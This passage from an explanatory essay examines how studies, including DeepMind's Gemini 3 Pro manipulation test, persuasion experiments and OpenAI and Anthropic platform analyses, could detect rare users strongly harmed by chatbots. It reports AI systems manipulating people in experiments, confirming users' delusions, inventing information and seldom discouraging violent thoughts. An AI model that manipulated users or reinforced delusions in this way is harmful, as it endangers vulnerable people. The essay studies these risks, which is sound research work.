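Akbulut and colleagues summarise each comparison as an odds ratio. In the finance studies, 327 people changed sides after talking with the manipulative chatbot and 175 did not, so the odds of changing were 1.87. With the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 4.51. If one more person in 10,000 had changed sides because of the chatbot, the ratio would have risen by about 0.0015.

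The decisions about money are no better for this purpose, because many people in the control groups made them too. In the policy studies, 12% agreed to donate. At that rate, detecting an excess of 1 in 10,000 would require about 166 million people per arm, according to the formula from the vaccine trials. The individual ratings would be more useful than any of these summaries, and Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data.

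### From the experiment to the release of Gemini 3 Pro

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the procedure it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

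Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied this standard two months later. It recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a manipulative chatbot and 189 read cards. The researchers measured changes of opinion, donations and petition signatures, and compared the groups using odds ratios. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from each other.

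Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near the alert thresholds and that the model had not reached the critical level. Its report doesn't give the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders cannot judge how large the safety margin was. Akbulut and colleagues say their nine studies expand on the results in this report and in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, the summary released with the model.

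A test of this size can detect a large average effect, but it can easily miss a difference between two models. Suppose 421 people talked with each model, half of them began on the opposite side, and about half of those changed sides. One model's odds of success would have to be about 1.5 times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. If strong responders are one in ten thousand people, a sample of 421 has a 4% chance of including any.

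The participants were also all British. When Akbulut and colleagues later compared countries, the Indian participants differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A UK result may therefore be a poor guide even to the model's average effects in India.

The definition of the critical level does not specify whether rare effects count. The word "systematically" suggests an effect on many people, but expected harm depends on both how many people a model harms and how badly, so a severe effect on 1 user in 10,000 could count if enough people use the model. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls the manipulation level exploratory, and its section on manipulation sets no maximum for the share of users who may respond strongly. This version also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but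 not severe. These levels cover weapons and misalignment, but not manipulation.

Other developers also discuss manipulation or related ideas. Akbulut and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and a 2024 study in which Anthropic measured how persuasive its models were.

A company could set an explicit limit, for example that a conversation with its model should move fewer than 1 user in 10,000 by more than 50 points. Even if researchers could recognise every strong responder, showing that a model met this limit would require them to have about 30,000 people talk with it and find no strong responders among them. That is about seventy times as many as talked with the chatbot in the release test.

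### The best case for each study

In the nine studies, between 1,059 and 1,193 people discussed each subject with each version of the chatbot. If none of the people in a group that size responded strongly, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 1 in 353 to 1 in 398. The limits for individual countries would be weaker. The country samples ranged from 838 people for health in India to 1,362 for policy in the US, so if a third of each sample talked with a given version, the limits would be between 1 in 93 and 1 in 151.

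Combining all 6,812 people who talked with either version lowers the limit to 1 in 2,271. But this counts conversations about funds, immigration and farm subsidies as the same treatment. The two-thirds of participants who discussed other topics provide no evidence about how many people would respond strongly only to investment advice.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a larger project, with two experiments on 19,145 people from Prolific. In the first, chatbots argued either that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees or that the US federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. Control participants watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, and some people in the immigration experiment watched a campaign advertisement instead. The chatbots raised support for the immigration policy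 by 20.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9), compared with 13.5 for the advertisement (standard error 1.3).

These averages are precise, but one extra supporter in 10,000 would raise the first by only 0.01 points, a ninetieth of its standard error. Chen and colleagues also reduced a five-point scale to two categories for their main results, so a move from neutral to mild agreement counts the same as one from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In their second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, which would help in a search for strong responders because it left people more room to move toward the chatbot's position.

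The next table gives the best case for the main persuasion studies, assuming that the researchers would recognise every strong responder and found none.

| Study | People who talked with a persuasive AI | Best-case upper limit on the rate | Chance of including anyone from a one-in-ten-thousand group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro release test | 421 | 1 in 140 | 4% |
| AI compared with canvassers, donation experiment | 1,528 | 1 in 509 | 14% |
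| Conspiracy dialogues, four experiments | 3,996 | 1 in 1,332 | 33% |
| Voter dialogues, three elections | 5,954 | 1 in 1,985 | 45% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, nine studies | 6,812 | 1 in 2,271 | 49% |
| Petition experiments, two studies | about 12,300 | 1 in 4,100 | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues, two experiments | fewer than 19,145 | weaker than 1 in 6,400 | less than 85% |
| UK political persuasion, largest arm | 26,104 | 1 in 8,700 | 93% |

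None of these studies could exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000. Most rows also combine different models or subjects, and models differ even in their average effects. On immigration, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. Everyone in the last row talked with GPT-4o, but they discussed hundreds of different issues.

### People and conversations that the studies leave out

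All these limits apply only to people like the participants, and strong responders may be rarer among paid volunteers than among users. In the earlier example, all the strong responders belonged to a susceptible 1% of users who joined survey panels at a tenth of the usual rate, so strong responders made up 1 in 10,000 users but only about 1 in 100,000 panel members.

A sample of 6,812 people from this panel would include about seven susceptible people. It would have a 7% chance of including a strong responder, compared with 49% for a representative sample. If none of the seven responded strongly, up to about a third of the susceptible group, or about 1 user in 300, could still be strong responders. That is far above the apparent limit of 1 in 2,271.

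Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. Here they could count each of the seven ten times, but they would still have only seven people's answers. They would also have to know what makes someone susceptible. Weighting by age, sex and country doesn't correct the underrepresentation of a group defined by, say, loneliness or a recent bereavement, unless those demographics happen to identify its members.

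Some participants are also lost from the data after they join. In the two petition experiments, researchers assigned 18,729 participants to a conversation. Of these, 640 left before giving their final answers and 139 failed an attention check. A group that makes up one in ten thousand people would account for only about two of the participants assigned. Removing inattentive participants makes sense when estimating an average, but someone in great distress might well fail an attention check.

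The conversations were also short. Participants in the petition experiments talked for about seven minutes on average, and those in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues typed a median of 68 words. Months of daily use may have quite different effects, and platforms' own data are better for studying those effects.

Ethical rules also limit what these experiments can test. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so participants risked only small bonuses on invented products and then had to watch a debriefing video and pass a quiz about it. The researchers could make the model more aggressive with simulated users than with real people, so the most manipulative version never talked to a human. The vaccine trials could count the harm itself because the infants stood to benefit from the vaccine. A manipulative chatbot offers participants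 no comparable benefit, and an ethics committee would probably not approve testing one on people in a mental health crisis.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. Their experiments took place outside ordinary life and used only text. They did not test highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship or romance. One might expect to find strong responders in all of these cases.

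### Changes of belief and changes of behaviour

Researchers cannot try to provoke dangerous actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they could infer the risk from changes on a belief scale instead. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Signing required a name and an email address. About a fifth of participants had a neutral conversation instead.

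The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. As in the debunking experiments, this difference is a lower bound on the share of people who responded, so in the second experiment at least about 20% of people would have signed after a persuasive conversation but not after a neutral one. Effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people donated an extra £0.08 on average from bonuses of £0.50 to £4.

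The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment. It was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

With so few points, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Errors in the estimated effects also tend to shrink a correlation towards zero.

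Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to give people facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Similarly, in the finance studies at Google DeepMind, the manipulative chatbot more than tripled the odds that people changed sides, but its effect on requests to speak to a real adviser was small and not statistically significant.

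Belief scales could therefore miss the people who matter most, those a chatbot persuades to do something dangerous. Suppose a man is already certain that a local official is corrupt, and a chatbot persuades him to threaten her. His belief was 100 both before and after the conversation, so a search for 50-point changes would miss him. Another person might go from 20 to 80 without ever acting on it. Even a study showing that at most 1 person in 10,000 has a large change of belief would not show that dangerous actions are equally rare.

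The correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds most were also the ones who signed. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this. Any such analysis would have to account for people's initial views, because committed supporters have little room to change their rating and are probably more willing to sign.

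An advantage of counting actions rather than changes of belief is that some actions are very rare without the treatment. If 1 person in 10,000 would take an action anyway and the chatbot doubled that number, an experiment would need about 235,000 people per arm, as in the vaccine calculations, instead of many millions. But 235,000 is about thirty times the number of people who had a persuasive conversation in the larger petition experiment, and the action would have to be harmless enough for an ethics committee to allow it.

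## Facebook and ChatGPT: evidence from whole user populations

Online platforms can run experiments on far more people than survey panels can supply. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tested a reminder to vote on every adult in the United States who opened the site, about 61 million people. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the results.

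### The Facebook turnout experiments

One group of 60,055,176 users saw a banner with a link to polling places, a button reading "I Voted", a count of the people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,044 saw the banner without the pictures, and a control group of 613,096 saw no banner. The control group was small because Facebook wanted to encourage as many people as possible to vote, according to National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*.

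| Outcome | Groups compared | Difference in percentage points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked "I Voted" | Banner with pictures, banner without | 2.08 | 0.05 |
| Looked up a polling place | Banner with pictures, banner without | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Voted, according to public records | Banner with pictures, no banner | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Voted, according to public records | Banner without pictures, no banner | 0.00 | 0.28 |

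The researchers could match only 6.3 million users to voting records. If the match rate was the same in every group, the voting comparison had about 63,000 controls, which is why its standard errors are much larger than those for clicks.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the banner with pictures brought about 60,000 extra people to the polls directly, and another 280,000 through close friends who had seen it. This indirect effect means the control group was not entirely untreated. About 98% of users saw the pictures, so most of a control user's friends had seen them too, and those friends may have led some control users to vote.

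Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with 254 million eligible accounts. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15.1 million of them to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among the 14,458,236 people assigned to see both the banner and posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91% among the 150,139 assigned to see neither. The difference of 0.17 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.4, so the main effect was not statistically significant even with over 14 million people treated. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The result became significant mainly because the estimate rose, since the interval was only slightly narrower.

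### Why size alone is not enough

An excess of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01 percentage points, a seventeenth of the standard error for voting in the 2010 experiment. Even if every user had been matched to voting records and about half had voted, the comparison with all 613,096 controls would have had a standard error of 0.064 points, more than six times the excess.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the control group, so showing the banner to another 500 million people would hardly reduce it. Dividing the 61 million users equally between the banner and no banner would reduce it more, but the standard error would still be 0.013 percentage points. The experiment would need about 390 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess.

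As in the vaccine trials, the same excess is much easier to detect when the outcome is rarer. The next table shows this using Facebook's actual group sizes and a hypothetical banner effect of one extra event per 10,000 people.

| Rate of the event without the banner | Standard error in percentage points | Size of the excess in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.8 |
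| 0.1% | 0.0041 | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.0013 | 7.8 |

In the last row, about 61 controls experience the event. About 6,000 treated people would experience it if the banner had no effect, but with the excess, 12,000 do. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

A rare yes-or-no outcome also gives more information about individuals than an average on a belief scale. The treatment can cause the event in a person, prevent it or make no difference, so the average effect is the share of people in whom it causes the event minus the share in whom it prevents it. Multiplying that difference by the number of people treated gives a net count of responders.

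When an outcome is common, that net count can be far smaller than the number of responders. On the 2012 turnout figures, the share of people who voted only because of Facebook's messages could be anything from 0.17% to 26%, with the top of the range requiring that almost as many people stayed at home because of them. The range is much narrower for a rare outcome. If an event happens to 1 person in 10,000 without treatment and 2 in 10,000 with it, the treatment must cause the event in at least 1 person in 10,000 and at most 2, since only 2 experience it. Apart from sampling error, researchers would know the number of responders to within a factor of two, without identifying any of them. These people would count as strong responders only if the event were important enough.

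### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

One of the longest randomised experiments on chatbots is much smaller. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 981 people completed four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. They told participants to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Every week, participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

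For the same amount of use, people in the two voice groups ended slightly less dependent than those in the text group, by about 0.07 and 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences are hard to interpret because the voices also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo part of the benefit of random assignment.

Participants who talked for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they had chosen how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain the small average fall in loneliness.

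The trial is even less informative about extreme reactions. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The researchers checked for extreme use and found none. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% were not in the final sample. The exclusion rules removed anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row or was more than 72 hours late with a weekly survey.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked for heavy users on the platform itself. It ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. It also followed people who had at some point been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on a given day, and compared them with randomly chosen users of the same feature. A small number of people accounted for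 a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The trial and the platform data are complementary, as Phang and colleagues say, but neither could show how heavy use affects that small group, because the platform study was not randomised and most people in the trial stopped after five minutes.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress and reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the shares of all weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, or unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one category. The last two columns apply the same rates to the 981 people in the trial.

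| Sign | Share of weekly users | Expected number among 981 people | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 | 77% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.5 | 77% |

Even if different people showed signs of possible psychosis or mania each week, the trial would have had only about three such people over four weeks, spread across nine groups. If one version of ChatGPT doubled the weekly rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, researchers would need about 34,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

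The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplies these percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with suicidal thoughts. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed.

Some of these people would have been ill anyway. Suppose that 0.05% of adults would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that people in this state are 1.4 times as likely as others to use ChatGPT, perhaps because they are awake at night and have nobody to talk to. Then 0.07% of users would show these signs even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The figure would also be 0.07% if ChatGPT caused thousands of cases and prevented equally many. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a comparable group of people who don't use ChatGPT or who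 use a different version.

It can also leave out people the chatbot harms. Someone may become deluded without writing anything a classifier would recognise, or may be too ill to use ChatGPT that week. None of OpenAI's three categories covers adopting a false political belief.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. It also says that a system that finds a useful share of the real cases will produce some false alarms. These can outnumber the real cases, as they can when researchers use large changes on a belief scale to identify strong responders.

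Suppose 100 of a million users (1 in 10,000) show signs of psychosis. Even a classifier that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 of the other users would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The company would report a rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged users would be real cases.

If researchers know how often the classifier makes each kind of error, they can correct the estimate:

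true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of real cases detected − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. But the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the researchers believe it is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, they get about 2 in 10,000, twice the true rate. If they believe it is 0.11%, the estimate is negative. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require about 384,000 users known to be free of the signs.

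OpenAI's published shares are about the same size as the 0.109% in this example. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 users could produce the entire figure for psychosis and mania without detecting any real cases. That is an extreme possibility, but outsiders cannot rule it out because OpenAI's post includes no error rates.

### What conversations and health records add

Researchers at Anthropic looked for signs that conversations with its chatbot, Claude, had distorted people's beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers found severe potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a user's delusions and inventing information, in 0.076% of the conversations.

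The team also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened, such as a user saying that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy and then confronting the supposed conspirators. The classifiers found such distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that appeared to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it.

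The first rate is nearly 5 in 10,000, and it covers users who resemble strong responders more closely than anyone in OpenAI's categories. The narrow interval reflects only sample size. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that does not show how often the classifier wrongly reports something this rare. They caution against treating the rates as precise measurements and suggest that the true rates are probably higher, because users may not recognise the harm or return to mention it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false positives could outnumber them.

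The rates are per conversation, and the researchers examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so one person with a persistent delusion could account for dozens of them. In most of the distorting conversations, users were already looking for confirmation and built on what Claude told them, so some might have reached the same conclusions without it. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs were more likely than average to give Claude a thumbs-up, which suggests few of them would report a problem.

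Other researchers start with people who have come to harm. According to Folhapress' *Chatbots podem alimentar delírios típicos de surto psicótico, diz estudo inédito* (2026), a team led by Jared Moore at Stanford analysed almost 400,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them only 16.7% of the time. This kind of evidence can show how a conversation goes wrong but not how often that happens, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm.

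With health records, researchers can at least calculate a rate. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' records for mentions of AI and found 28 people whose chatbot use had worsened their condition and blurred their sense of what was real. They made up 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there.

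In 18 of the 28 cases, AI had reinforced ideas that were already distorted. In three, it seemed to have triggered symptoms in previously healthy people. These three are the most likely to be strong responders, and they make up about 1 in 70,000 of the centre's psychiatric patients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 350,000, and any of the three might have become ill without AI.

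The rate among all chatbot users could be higher or lower. Psychiatric patients are probably more vulnerable than most users, but some may never have used a chatbot, and the records mention AI only if somebody brought it up. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, highlights that 61% of the 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis. Kommersant reports 17.6% among patients whose AI use was neutral. New patients may be more susceptible, or doctors may ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis first appears.

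### Randomising versions across a platform

A developer could combine the strengths of the trial and the platform data by randomly assigning versions of a chatbot to millions of its ordinary users. For example, it could give a new safeguard to a random group a month before everyone else, then count how many people in each group experienced a few serious events chosen beforehand.

If 0.07% of users would show signs of psychosis or mania anyway, an experiment would need about 1.2 million people per arm to detect an excess of 1 in 10,000. Each arm would include 0.1% of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026. With 12 million people per arm, the experiment could detect an excess of about 3 in 100,000.

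Classifier errors would be less damaging here than in OpenAI's estimates, because false alarms occur in both arms and cancel out on average, though they still add noise. If the event really happened to 1 person in 10,000 without the change and 2 in 10,000 with it, the classifier from the example would raise the required sample from about 235,000 people per arm to 2.2 million, which a large platform could provide.

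However, the classifier's errors cancel only if they are equally common in both arms, and a new version of the chatbot might change how common they are. A warmer chatbot could encourage people to confide more, so the classifier might flag more of them even if nobody's health had changed. A version that quickly referred people to a crisis line might end the conversation before the clearest signs appeared. An outcome recorded outside the chat, such as a hospital admission, would avoid this problem.

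In its 2012 experiment, Facebook sent some people in the banner group a phone notification about the election, which led some of them to log in when they otherwise would not have. The people who logged in were no longer comparable between groups, so Jones and colleagues had to analyse everyone they had matched, including people who never saw the banner. A new version of ChatGPT could likewise attract some users and drive others away, so developers would need to follow everyone they had assigned, including people who stopped using the product.

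To measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, rather than the difference between two versions, researchers would need to withhold it from a randomly chosen group. Many people in that group would probably use a competitor's chatbot instead.

None of the OpenAI and Anthropic studies described here both randomly assigned versions across a platform and reported rare outcomes. Sharma and colleagues did not use random assignment, but their single week of Anthropic data was almost large enough to detect a rise of 1 in 10,000 from a background rate of 0.048%. That would take about 830,000 conversations per arm, if each came from a different person, and they had 1.5 million in total.

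OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes newer tests in which OpenAI's models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses to simulated users. Those figures measure what the models write, but a randomised release could have shown whether fewer users came to harm. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the gap in public knowledge on the companies deliberately withholding information.

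### Consent and privacy

Facebook's users did not know they were part of an experiment, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How A Facebook Experiment Increased Real World Election Turnout*. Many people would forgive a secret experiment with reminders to vote, but secretly varying how a chatbot responds to someone who may be suicidal is much harder to defend, especially if the company already believes one version is safer.

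Participants in the ChatGPT trial gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved the trial. If researchers asked for consent across a whole platform, the volunteers would again be unrepresentative, and telling people that a study is about delusions might change what they say to the chatbot. A more acceptable design might compare two versions when experts disagree about which is better, or randomise the order in which users receive an update that cannot reach everyone at once. An independent board could stop the experiment early, as one could in the rotavirus vaccine trials.

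Privacy is a separate objection. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers so that nobody had to read the conversations, and stored only the categories. But an account label such as "possible psychosis" is sensitive even without the conversation, and linking accounts to hospital records would be more intrusive. The Facebook researchers faced a milder version of this problem with voting records. They used a group-level matching method, described in *Yahtzee*, that kept users anonymous.

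A similar method might work for hospital admissions. Somebody would still have to link the records securely, but the researchers would not need to see individual conversations or diagnoses. The basic comparison for each yes-or-no outcome requires only four totals: the number of people assigned to each version and the number in each group who had the event.
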